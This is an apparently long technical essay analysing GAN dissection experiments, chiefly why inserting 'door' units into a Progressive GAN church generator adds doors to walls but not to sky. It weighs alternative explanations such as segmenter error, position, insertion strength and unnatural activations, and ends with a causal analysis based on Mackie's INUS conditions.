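The two papers describe results for doors on buildings, windows, bricks, trees and sky, and the thesis adds grass, but none of them mentions water. Water seems to appear in the generated churches at least sometimes, because the same chart includes a unit that matches the lower half of areas the segmenter labels as sea. Adding a door to water might not fail as it does in the sky, because water can reflect a church and its door, so the photographs may contain door-like shapes in water but not in the sky. Settling this would require testing water as a separate background.

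The measurements for doors also come only from generated churches. In 2018, Bau and colleagues intervened in generators of conference rooms, kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms as well, but for those rooms they report only the effects of switching units off. These results show that units affect objects in other scenes, but not whether an inserted object depends on its background there as it does in churches. Bedrooms have no open sky, so a test there would need other backgrounds where a door clearly doesn't belong, such as a ceiling or a bed.

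The result may not hold for StyleGAN, a later family of image generators. Bau worked with StyleGAN models in his thesis, but instead of forcing units on at one location in a single picture, he changed the network's weights, which affects every picture with a similar context. The StyleGAN work therefore neither repeats nor contradicts the door experiment.

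## How the inserted signal fades or grows in later layers

An insertion gives the door units the same values on a wall and in the sky, but only the wall gets a door. The difference must arise between layer 4 and the finished image. In 2018, Bau and colleagues wrote that a choice made in layer 4 can be "vetoed later" if the object doesn't suit its context. "Vetoed" suggests that something in the network acts against the door, which may be right, but they listed as open questions why a door can't go in the sky and how the generator suppresses the signal. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) repeats both questions. In 2020, Bau and colleagues wrote that a learned "computational structure" prevents misplaced doors, but they didn't trace how it works.

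### Following the change from layer to layer

To look for the mechanism, Bau and colleagues inserted the 20 door units at a sample of single locations in layer 4 and measured how much each later layer changed. Raw changes are hard to compare, because one unit may typically have activations around 20 and another around 0.5. They therefore divided each unit's change by that unit's average absolute activation and took the mean over the layer. In symbols, this is approximately

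$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{u=1}^{N_\ell} \frac{\mathbb{E}_p\,\big|\tilde r_{u,p} - r_{u,p}\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{z,p}\,\big|r_{u,p}\big|}$$

where $N_\ell$ is the number of units in layer $\ell$, and $r$ and $\tilde r$ are the activations without and with the insertion. If the first unit above changes by 1 and the second by 0.1, their relative changes are 0.05 and 0.2, and the mean is 0.125.

The change grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, the last one before the colour output, it was larger for insertions near a building than for those near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues also plotted insertions that visibly changed the picture separately from those that didn't. Their text doesn't give the size of the gap between the two groups or the number of locations sampled.

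The unequal changes in layer 14 show that wall and sky insertions already differ inside the generator. If the changes had been equally large everywhere, the segmenter would have been a more likely source of the contrast.

### Why the tracing does not identify a veto

The mean change grows up to layer 12, but the door signal itself may be weakening as it spreads to more activations. An insertion changes 20 of the 32,768 activations in layer 4. If each changes by five times its unit's typical size, the mean change over the layer is 20 × 5 / 32,768, or about 0.003. By layer 12, the affected region can cover 35% of the grid, and all units there may respond. If each of these activations changes by only 5% of its unit's typical size, the mean is 0.35 × 0.05, or about 0.018. In this example, the mean grows almost sixfold while the typical change at an affected activation becomes a hundred times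 smaller. The real figures may be quite different.

The decline after layer 12 is also hard to interpret. In the living-room generator, units from layer 10 onward matched materials, edges and colours. If the church generator is similar, the peak may simply be where the network draws the door's outline and surface.

Separating visible from invisible insertions adds less than it seems to, because the output layer computes each pixel's colour from the layer-14 values at that pixel alone, so any visible effect requires a change in layer 14. Knowing the layer where the two groups first diverge would be more useful. A split at layer 5 would point to the first computation after the insertion, and a split at layer 10 would point to a much later one.

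The measure also counts a unit that rises by 2 the same as one that falls by 2, so a large change could come from a door taking shape or from units that counteract it. A small change could mean that later units cancelled the signal or that they never responded to it.

### Missing support and inhibition

A toy unit shows how to tell the last two possible mechanisms apart. Let $d$ be the door signal that reaches a later unit, with $d = 4$ after an insertion. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

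Under missing support, the door signal is too weak on its own and needs help from a building signal $b$, which is 3 on a wall and 0 in the sky:

$$\text{ReLU}(d + b - 5)$$

Under inhibition, the door signal is strong enough on its own, but a sky signal $s$ counts against it. This signal is 0 on a wall and 3 in the sky:

$$\text{ReLU}(d - 2s)$$

| Output after insertion ($d = 4$) | Wall | Sky | Sky signal removed ($b = s = 0$) |
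|---|---|---|---|
| Missing support | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inhibition | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both units draw a door on the wall and nothing in the sky, so the door results alone don't distinguish them. When the sky signal is removed, the first unit stays at 0 because it still lacks a building signal, while the second rises to 4. The reverse test adds a building signal of 3 to the sky and leaves the sky signal in place. The first unit then gives 2 and the second stays at 0.

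"Veto" is the right word only if the sky signal inhibits the door signal. If the door signal fades because it lacks support from its surroundings, nothing in the sky is suppressing it, and it would fade just as much in an empty patch with no sky signal.

The tracing experiment can't separate the two mechanisms either. The real generator uses a leaky ReLU, which keeps a fifth of a negative sum. With that function, and with $d$ going from 0 to 4, the same toy units change as follows:

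| Mechanism and location | Before insertion | After insertion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing support, wall | −0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Missing support, sky | −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Inhibition, wall | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Inhibition, sky | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Either mechanism produces a large change on the wall and a small one in the sky, which is the pattern in layer 14. In this example, the two sky changes are identical.

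A real unit in layer 5 sums 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 inputs, some with positive weights and some with negative, so it may well combine the two mechanisms. For example, $\text{ReLU}(d + b - s - 3)$ gives 4 on the wall, 0 in the sky and 1 once the sky signal is gone. A faint door in the real test would suggest such a mixture.

To test whether sky units inhibit doors, one could switch off the sky units at and around a location while forcing the door units on. Layer 4 has units that match sky, so these are the candidates to switch off. However, the generator may draw a wall in place of the missing sky, and the wall would then support the door. A control image with the sky units off and no door insertion would show whether this happens. If the control shows no building and the insertion still adds a door, inhibition is the better explanation. Bau and colleagues don't report such a test.

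### Walls behind trees

In the closest existing result, Bau and colleagues switched off tree units in layer 4 of the church generator in 2020. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, as if the trees had been hiding them. They concluded that the generator computes more detail than it needs for the finished picture.

This looks like inhibition, where layer 4 contains a wall that stays invisible while the tree units are active. However, later layers could instead be filling the gap with whatever suits the neighbouring locations, with no hidden wall at that spot. The example pictures don't show which happens.

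If hidden walls do exist, a door inserted on a tree may fail to appear for a different reason than one inserted in the sky. The building could still support the door, and the later layers might even compute one that stays hidden behind the tree, like the wall. One could test this by forcing the door units on and switching the tree units off, then comparing the result with an image in which only the tree units are off. If a door appeared only in the first image, the tree would have been hiding it. There is no similar reason to expect a wall behind the sky above a church, so it would be a mistake to assume that the same mechanism explains both failures.

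### Normalisation can weaken the same insertion

The normalisation step can also weaken the signal, even if no weight specifically opposes doors. In PyTorch code for this network, each layer starts by dividing its input by the root mean square, so layer 5 normalises the values forced in layer 4 before its first filter uses them.

Suppose the 20 door units are at 5 and the other 492 units at the location have a root mean square of 1. The root mean square of all 512 is then

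$$\sqrt{\frac{20 \times 5^2 + 492 \times 1^2}{512}} \approx 1.39$$

and each door unit enters the filters of layer 5 at 5 / 1.39, or about 3.6. If the other units have a root mean square of 3, the divisor rises to 3.10 and the door units enter at only 1.6. The insertion is identical in layer 4 but less than half as strong one step later.

This would be a crude form of inhibition, since any strong activity at the location would weaken the door signal, whether or not it was related to sky. It would explain the door results only if activations were generally stronger in sky and trees than on walls, which Bau and colleagues don't report. It also complicates the test with sky units, because switching off strongly active units raises the normalised value of the door units. A careful version of the test would adjust the forced values so that the door units had the same strength after normalisation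 whether the sky units were on or off.

### How far context can act after layer 4

The surroundings can influence an inserted door only through the 3×3 filters, so their influence has a limited range. Karras and colleagues placed two 3×3 convolutions on each grid after layer 4. Each convolution extends the range by one cell on every side, and the cells cover less of the image as the grids get finer.

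| Layers | Grid | Pixels per cell | Added reach on each side | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 4 | 8 | 56 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 1 | 2 | 62 |

The total is

$$2 \times (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 62 \text{ pixels}$$

which is just under the width of two layer-4 locations. No other operation extends the reach. Upsampling only copies cells, normalisation combines units at the same location only, and the output layer is a 1×1 convolution.

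The 32×32 patch that corresponds to a layer-4 location depends only on that location and the 24 neighbours in the 5×5 block around it. Changes to the other 39 locations cannot affect the patch. More than half of this reach across neighbouring locations comes from layers 5 and 6, and by layer 12 only two pixels of it are left. If layers 13 or 14 suppressed a door inserted in the sky, they would have to rely almost entirely on information about the sky already present at that spot.

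The generator can still take the rest of the scene into account when it draws a door. Layer 1 computes every cell of its 4×4 grid from all 512 random numbers, so each layer-4 location can already contain information about the whole picture. For instance, a sky location could encode that a tower stands on the far side of the image. This context must be in the 5×5 block by layer 4, because the later layers can't use information from further away.

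The same calculation proves that some change to layer 4 can put a piece of door in the sky. If we copy the 5×5 block around a door's location in one church into the sky of another, the later layers perform exactly the same calculations for the central patch as in the first church and produce the same pixels. This requires only that both blocks fit inside the 8×8 grid, which they do when centered on the 16 innermost locations. For the other 48, the filters run over the edge of the grid, and the results may differ.

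The later layers of this generator can produce a door high up in the picture. Whether they do depends on the activations within the block. This is a weak control, because the copied block may bring a piece of wall with it. The remaining question is how much of the block has to change before a door appears.

### Overwriting every unit at one location

A useful intermediate test is to set all 512 units at a single sky location to $k$, the average values for a door location. The 24 neighbouring locations keep their sky activations, so the test shows how much the neighbours matter. Bau and colleagues don't give a separate result for the sky.

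If the door appears when 512 units are overwritten but not when 20 are, the sky activations in neighbouring locations are not enough to prevent it, and the obstacle was in the other 492 units at the location itself. It would still be unclear whether that obstacle was inhibition or missing support, because overwriting those units both removes the sky signal and supplies a building signal. The average door location is on a building, so its values include whatever is typical of walls.

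If there is still no door, but the same values do produce one on a wall, the neighbours are the most likely cause. They might inhibit the door, or they might fail to provide the wall it needs around it. Setting them to zero, like setting $b = s = 0$ in the toy example, would help to distinguish these explanations. If a door appears among zeros but not among sky, that would suggest the neighbours inhibit it. If it appears only when wall surrounds it, that would suggest it lacks the support it needs.

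In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a similar technique to visualise a StyleGAN2 church generator. They kept the features at one location, set all the others to zero, and obtained an arrangement of shapes in a small region. At least in that generator, then, a single location can produce recognisable output on its own. But a layer that is zero almost everywhere is very unlike any that occurs in normal generation, so if no door appeared in this test, that would be weaker evidence than if one did.

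### Why StyleGAN needs a separate analysis

The 62-pixel limit depends on a design in which the random input enters only at the first layer. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed this. StyleGAN begins with a learned constant grid, which is the same for every image. A separate network turns the random input into a vector $w$, and each layer derives its own scales and offsets, called a style, from $w$. After each convolution, the generator applies

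$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

where $x_i$ is the complete map of unit $i$, $\mu(x_i)$ and $\sigma(x_i)$ are its mean and standard deviation over all locations, and $y_{s,i}$ and $y_{b,i}$ are the scale and offset from the style.

Each StyleGAN layer applies its style, a scale and offset, equally at every location. Information about the whole picture can therefore reach an inserted door in later layers without passing through neighbouring cells. Copying a 5×5 block from one church to another would no longer guarantee the same pixels, because the later layers would apply the second church's styles. A StyleGAN version of the door test could keep the insertion fixed and swap only the later styles. If the door then disappeared, the shared style would be part of its context. Style can't fully explain where doors appear, though, because wall and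 sky in the same picture share it. StyleGAN also adds random noise in every layer, so a comparison with and without the insertion has to reuse the same noise.

Normalising by the mean and standard deviation gives a local change a second long-distance route. Suppose an 8×8 map has 32 values of 1 and 32 of −1. If a single value rises from 1 to 16, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.2, and the gap between the other high and low values shrinks from 2 to about 0.9 after normalisation. The change at one location has altered the whole map before the style is applied. In a Progressive GAN, one step after layer 4, the same change could affect only nearby cells.

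Many StyleGAN images contained blobs that resembled water droplets. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) suspected that the generator produced them because normalising by a feature map's statistics let a strong local spike rescale the signal elsewhere. The droplets disappeared when they removed the normalisation step. StyleGAN2 instead divides the weights of each convolution by a factor that depends on the weights and the style, not on the activations. An inserted door can therefore no longer rescale distant locations through the map's statistics, but the shared style still scales the weights in every layer and can still affect the inserted signal.

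## Other explanations for a missing door

In 2020, Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator had learned a structure that prevents it from drawing a door in the sky. The low count of doors in the sky doesn't establish this by itself. The segmenter may have missed doors, or the generator may respond to height in the picture rather than to sky. The insertion may have been too weak or too small, or the forced activations may have been so unusual that we can learn little from them about how the generator normally works.

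### A door that the segmenter misses

The segmenter learned to recognise doors from photographs in which nearly every door is in a wall. If it uses the wall as evidence for the door, it may label a door-shaped patch in the sky as something else, leaving the door count at zero.

Its accuracy is modest, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects. That figure is an average over many classes, so it doesn't show how well the segmenter finds doors. Low accuracy alone also can't explain the contrast between walls and sky. Let $\rho_b$ be the share of new door pixels on background $b$ that the segmenter finds. If it never reports a door that isn't there, the measured effect is

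$$\hat\tau_b = \rho_b \, \tau_b$$

If $\rho_b$ is 0.5 everywhere, every bar in the chart is half its correct height, and the ratio between walls and sky stays the same. The objection holds only if $\rho_{\text{sky}}$ is far below $\rho_{\text{wall}}$.

There is good evidence that context affects segmenters. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a segmenter of the same design, also trained on ADE20K but with 140 classes. They removed one object at a time from a photograph, used a second network to fill the hole, and checked how the labels of the remaining objects changed. Removing a car significantly affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. When a plant was removed from its pot, the segmenter often relabeled the pot as a trash can. On unedited photographs, the IoU for sidewalks was 0.67 with a car in view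 and 0.40 without one, although streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons too.

Context can also lead the segmenter to label objects that aren't there. In one of the paper's examples, it marked a sidewalk where there was none. It might label a dark smudge on a church as a door because the smudge is on a façade, and that would raise the door count for buildings.

The segmenter also makes errors on unrealistic pictures. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues describe bedrooms from an earlier type of GAN, some of them badly distorted. The segmenter's labels for these pictures linked some units to "sky", "ground" and "building", which don't belong in a bedroom. These false matches disappeared when the researchers left out the units that were most active in unrealistic images. The church generator makes better pictures, but a church with a door in the sky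 would also be unlike anything in the segmenter's training set.

A newer segmenter might not solve the problem. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) tests two later models, SETR and Mask2Former, on objects outside their training classes. Several times, the models labeled such an object as a common class next to it, even though the two looked nothing alike. Doors are a familiar class, but a segmenter might similarly label a door surrounded by sky as "sky".

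The main reason to doubt that context explains the missing doors is that its effect seems too small. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 vision models on objects pasted onto increasingly unrelated backgrounds. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones, and nature scenes caused most of the interference. If the segmenter found 60% of door pixels on walls and 41% in the sky, a gap of 19 points, a generator that drew doors equally well in both places would have a sky count about two-thirds as high as its wall count, not close to zero. The segmenter might lose more accuracy than the models in that study, which named the object in a picture and did not label pixels, but it would have to miss nearly every door to explain the result.

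The tracing experiment provides evidence against the objection without relying on a segmenter. Insertions near trees and sky changed layer 14 less than insertions near buildings did. A smaller change could still contain a faint door, so the objection is less likely but not ruled out.

A calibration test would settle whether the segmenter overlooks misplaced doors. One could cut doors out of generated churches, paste them into generated skies and onto bare walls, and measure how many of their pixels the segmenter finds in each place. That would give $\rho_{\text{sky}}$ and $\rho_{\text{wall}}$ directly. A simpler test would compare the colours of each sky patch before and after the door units are activated, because a patch that hardly changes contains no new door for the segmenter to overlook.

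It also helps to record the segmenter's graded score for "door", because a count of winning labels can miss a partial effect. An insertion might raise the door score in the sky from 0.01 to 0.3, but if "sky" still scored higher, the count would show no effect. Similarly, Bersch and colleagues found cases in one of their models where many patches of the image pointed to the correct object but the final answer was wrong.

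### Height in the picture

Sky is usually at the top of a church picture and doors are near the bottom. The generator might therefore suppress doors above a certain height, regardless of what the picture shows there.

A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, yet it can distinguish the top from the bottom because the edges of the grid provide information about position. The network surrounds each grid with a border of zeros, called zero padding, so that a 3×3 filter has nine inputs even at the edge. If every weight and every activation were 1, the filter would output 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. Each further convolution carries this difference inwards.

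Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, tested how much generators depend on this signal. They removed the padding from a Progressive GAN for faces and measured the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The average distance rose from 4.1 to 8.5, and the generator no longer produced properly structured faces. Adding an explicit position code at the input reduced the distance to 5.7, which suggests that the missing position information caused most of the damage. In an older type of generator trained on LSUN bedrooms, the distance rose from 19.1 to 31.2 without padding and fell to 17.9 with the position code.

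Faces in that dataset are closely cropped, so position matters more there than in photographs of churches. Still, a Progressive GAN can learn to use position. It can get position information from padding and from its first layer, which computes each cell of its 4×4 grid with separate weights.

Xu and colleagues found that the signal from padding is distinctive at borders and corners but vague in the centre. In the church generator, padding can influence every location by layer 4. Its influence reaches the two innermost rows and columns of the 8×8 grid last, through the filters of layers 3 and 4.

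In the layers after layer 4, no influence can spread more than 62 pixels, so padding in those layers affects only pixels within that distance of the image border. The later layers therefore get no new information about position for patches at the 16 innermost locations. If height prevents a door there, information about height must already be in the layer-4 activations. Restricting the door test to these 16 locations would rule out the image edges as a direct cause.

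The results for other backgrounds are strong evidence that height is not the whole explanation. Trees often stand beside a church at the same height as its doors, yet inserting a door on a tree almost always fails. No door appears on grass, which is lower. Windows are often higher than doors, but insertions work best there. A rule based only on height would predict roughly the opposite order.

Horizontal position could rescue part of the explanation, since churches tend to be in the middle of the picture and trees at the sides. The deciding comparison should therefore hold the whole grid location constant. In the 2020 experiment, each of the 64 locations received 10,000 insertions, one per image. Suppose one location shows wall in 3,000 images and sky in 4,000. The difference at that location,

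$$\Delta_p = \tau_{\text{wall},p} - \tau_{\text{sky},p}$$

can't come from position, because $p$ is the same on both sides. If $\Delta_p$ stays large across locations, the content of the picture matters. If it shrinks towards zero while walls near the top also resist doors, height is the better explanation.

This comparison needs no new insertions if the individual results still exist. The two groups of images could still differ in other ways, since a picture with sky at its centre may also show a smaller or more distant church. Matching the images by the size of the church would help reduce that difference.

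### Too weak or too small an insertion

Forcing 20 units at one location may be too weak an intervention to produce a door in the sky. If so, the missing door would show only that a door cannot appear there at this strength.

In the toy units from the analysis of later layers, a door signal of 4 got through on the wall but not in the sky. A signal of 7 would get through in the sky too, whether the obstacle was missing support or inhibition, so neither mechanism blocks door signals of every strength.

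The area of an insertion may matter as much as its strength. A layer-4 location corresponds to 32×32 pixels, so a door 40 pixels wide and 60 high must overlap at least four locations. When the generator produces such a door without intervention, the door units are presumably active at several of them. An insertion at one location supplies only part of that pattern. The surroundings may supply the rest on a façade, but they can't in the sky.

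Experiments with language models show why failing to insert a door at normal strength is weak evidence that the model prohibits one. Researchers often "steer" language models by adding a fixed vector to their activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared such vectors with the natural change in activations between two tasks. In both settings they studied, steering had little effect at the natural scale, and the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the median natural change. Even transplanting the natural activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from transplanting activations through all the remaining layers. So a model can be capable of a behaviour and still not show it after a realistic change at a single layer.

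The comparison with the church generator is loose. All information about the picture passes through the generator's layer 4, so a realistic change there should be more likely to work than in a network with other routes to the output.

The strength of the door insertion was also reasonable. In 2018, Bau and colleagues used the average activation at real door locations, which was enough to add doors to buildings. If adding a door to the sky took a stronger activation, the effect would still depend on context. The objection that the insertion was too weak therefore challenges only the claim that doors in the sky are impossible, not the measured difference between buildings and sky.

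Testing this explanation by raising the forced values is complicated because layer 5 normalises them first. The table extends the earlier normalisation example to higher forced values, keeping the root mean square of the other 492 units at 1.

| Forced value (invented data) | Door units after normalisation | Typical size of the other units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.25 |
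| Without limit | 5.1 | 0 |

Quadrupling the forced value from 5 to 20 strengthens the door signal by only 37%, but it weakens everything else at the location by about two-thirds. At high values, the test mostly erases the sky, so a door that appeared at 20 might result more from the missing sky than from the stronger door units.

Patch size is therefore more useful to vary. One could force the 20 units on at the usual value in blocks of 1×1, 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 locations, both in sky and on walls. Larger blocks would not change the central patch, because no location outside the 5×5 block can affect it. If the central patch is still empty with a 5×5 block of active door units, the missing door cannot be explained by too small an area. A smaller set of trials at half, double and four times the usual value would show how steeply the effect depends on strength. The most informative result would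 be the smallest insertion that produces a door on each background.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Inserting a door into the sky combines door units at full strength with the activations of a patch of sky, and these may never occur together in an unaltered church picture. The generator's later layers learned from what the earlier layers produced during training, so training did not determine what they should do with a combination they never received.

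Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing individual values can easily create such a combination. In their simplest case, natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius $r$. One natural state is $(r, 0)$ and another is $(0, r)$. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

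$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

Suppose the natural activations of a door unit and a sky unit lie within a circle of radius $r$ centered at the origin. If $(r, 0)$ is a door and $(0, r)$ is sky, inserting the door into the sky produces $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle even though both parts are natural. The same problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the axes, where any value of one unit can occur with any value of the others. Door units and sky units are unlikely to be that independent.

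An unnatural state is harmless if the next layer's weights cancel the unusual part, because the output is then the same as without it. In other cases, the intervention activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which altering one unit makes the output newly sensitive to context. After the intervention, the network changes its answer once a context signal exceeds 0.75. Without it, the signal would have to reach 1, so between 0.75 and 1 the intervention creates the dependence on context. The difference between wall and sky could in principle arise this way. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers test an intervention in different contexts and report how far it departs from natural activations. Bau and colleagues compared different backgrounds, but they don't report this distance.

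A related possibility is that the later layers correct unusual activations in general. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, fed artificial activations into language models and found that they gradually came to behave like natural ones over subsequent layers. This suggests that the layers return activations towards familiar states. If the church generator does something similar, a patch with 492 unaltered units and 24 sky neighbours would revert to ordinary sky because the door was outnumbered, and the generator would need no specific rule about doors. It is still unclear whether image generators correct errors in this way, since the evidence comes from language models, which have a different architecture.

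The door experiment shouldn't be dismissed just because its activations are artificial. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that a steered activation in a language model almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt produces. Nearly every intervention would fail a standard of exact matches, including the successful door insertions on walls. The relevant comparison is between insertions in the sky and insertions on buildings. Those in the sky are probably much more unusual, because buildings have doors.

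The results for windows are partial evidence against this explanation. Insertion works best there, even though a patch with both window units and door units at full strength may also be unusual. But a 32×32-pixel patch can contain the edges of both a window and a door, so this mixture is probably less unusual than a door in the sky.

Measuring the distance from natural activations would show how much of the contrast this explains. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying language models that score answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance

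$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the altered activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. The library flags distances above 2 by default. That threshold would be useless for all 512 units of layer 4 together, since even a typical draw from a 512-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. A single Gaussian is also a poor description of churches. Sky and doors may form separate clusters, and a mixture of the two could lie in the empty space between them but close to the overall mean. The distance to the most similar natural location would be a safer measure.

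With such a measure, one could compare wall and sky insertions that are equally unusual. If doors still appear in walls but not in the sky, unusual activations can't explain the difference. To test for general error correction, one could force 20 unrelated units to equally unusual values in the sky as a control. If their effect fades as quickly as that of the door units, the failure isn't specific to doors.

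A stronger test would avoid artificial activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering a language model along a straight line with steering it along a path fitted to natural activations. The fitted path gave outputs closer to the model's normal ones. For the church generator, one could search typical random inputs for a picture in which the door units' activations are naturally high at a location that still becomes sky. If such pictures exist, the later layers discard door signals during normal operation. If the search finds none, the first four layers probably keep the door units' activations low in the sky, and the later layers may never have had to suppress a door there.

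Unusual activations also make it harder to interpret tests that vary the strength of the intervention. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a stronger intervention moves activations further from natural ones, so later layers decode them less reliably. If that is true of the generator, turning up the door units in the sky could make a door less likely, and a missing door at high strength would not show that sky blocks doors.

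### Which explanation is the biggest threat

Unusual activations are the most serious alternative explanation. They could produce the entire contrast between walls and sky even if the later layers had learned nothing about where doors belong, and the existing results can't rule this out. The contrast would still be real, but it would show how the generator reacts to interference rather than how it normally keeps doors out of the sky.

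The second explanation is that the insertion was too weak or covered too small an area. Some larger insertion would quite likely put a door-like shape in the sky, so adding a door there would be harder than on a wall rather than impossible. This would weaken the finding less than the first explanation would, because the generator would still treat the two backgrounds differently.

Height ranks third among these explanations. It probably contributes, because these generators depend heavily on position, but it doesn't explain why doors fail to appear on trees and grass.

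A segmenter error is the least likely explanation, because the segmenter would have to miss nearly every door in the sky, and the weaker changes in layer 14 would have to be explained separately. It would also be the most serious problem for the finding, since the missing doors would be in the pictures after all. Checking the sky patches for changed pixels takes the least work of these tests, so it makes sense to do it first.

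## What control over units does and does not give

Forcing the door units on adds doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so the units cause doors only in some contexts. How much an editor gains by controlling units depends on this limit and on how much of an object remains when its units are turned off.

### Causes that need help

Activating the 20 door units is not sufficient to produce a door, because activating them in the sky does not add one. It is also not necessary if the generator can draw a door without them.

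Everyday causes often fail both tests. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gives the example of a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were enough together, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, the result $P$ occurs exactly when

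$$(A \wedge X) \vee Y$$

where neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient by itself.

| | House fire | Door in a generated church |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, the INUS condition | Short circuit | 20 door units forced on |
| $X$, what it needs | Flammable material, no sprinkler | Suitable activations at and around the location |
| $Y$, other routes | Overturned oil stove, and so on | Any other activations that produce a door |

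The door units fit this pattern. They are not sufficient for a door on their own, because forcing them in the sky adds none. The wall is not sufficient either, because the unaltered picture has the same wall and no door. The units and the wall are sufficient together, because the church generator involves no chance after its random input, so the same church with the same forced values always gives the same door. Only $Y$, the other routes to a door, is uncertain. The claim doesn't depend on it, because Mackie calls a factor "at least" an INUS condition if it fits the formula with or without other routes.

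The claim is only that some suitable $X$ exists. It doesn't specify what $X$ is or how common it is, so a single successful insertion is enough to establish it. It also doesn't identify the mechanism, because $X$ can include things that must be present, like the flammable material, and things that must be absent, like the sprinkler. The door units would be an INUS condition whether the sky inhibits doors or merely fails to support them.

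The claim also applies to the 20 units as a group, and some of them may contribute nothing. To find out which ones matter in a given church, one would have to leave out one unit at a time and check whether the door still appears.

Which factor counts as the cause also depends on the comparison. Mackie points out that the virus answers the question "What causes influenza?" for people in general, but not for people who have all been exposed to it, because it can't explain why only some of them fall ill. Similarly, the door units explain why a wall has a door after the insertion and had none before. They can't explain why one insertion succeeds and another fails, because they have the same values in both, so the cause of that difference is the background.

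Theories of this kind, which define causes through regular patterns, lost ground among philosophers after David Lewis defined causes by what would have happened otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021). One difficulty for them is that a cock's crow regularly precedes the sunrise without causing it. This is less serious for a generator, because an experimenter can generate the same church with and without the insertion. Mackie himself later put this kind of comparison at the centre of his account. The University of Notre Dame's *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* explain that, for him, a cause is necessary in the circumstances if the effect would not have occurred without it. Inserting a door passes this test, since the unaltered picture has no door. For objects that the generator draws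 without intervention, the test is ablation.

### How much of an object survives

When Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 best tree units, almost half of the tree pixels remained, so these units matter for trees but are not necessary for all of them. The pictures had fewer and smaller trees, and the pixel count reflects both changes.

An experiment on image defects suggests that ablating 20 random units usually damages a picture only slightly. In 2018, Bau and colleagues searched a generator's layer 4 for units that draw visible flaws and ablated 20 of them. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Raters judged the edited picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons. Ablating 20 randomly chosen units left the FID at 43.17 and the raters evenly split.

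Observation alone can sometimes show that a unit is unnecessary. Unit 314 of the kitchen generator, for instance, predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but many large windows appear while it is inactive, so the generator can produce them without it. A group of units could still be necessary even if no single unit in it is.

Ablation also works better for some objects than for others. In each case below, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units chosen for that object and generator.

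| Generator | Object | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Churches | Trees | 53.3% fewer tree pixels |
| Conference rooms | People, curtains, windows | Mostly gone |
| Conference rooms | Tables, chairs | Smaller and sparser, but rarely gone |
| Bedrooms | Windows | About as hard to remove as conference tables and chairs |

Bau and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how far the generator has learned to vary whether an object appears. Chairs help define a conference room, so a generator trained on such rooms has not learned to leave them out. They add that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, and that the generator seems to have learned this pattern. It could only have learned it from photographs of bedrooms, so the relevant figure is how many of those show a window.

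The objects that resist removal may have more units. In the living-room generator, 65 units in layer 4 matched sofas, so ablating 20 would leave 45 in place. If chairs in conference rooms are spread over a similar number, ablating 20 units would shrink the chairs without removing them, even if the generator could easily produce an empty room.

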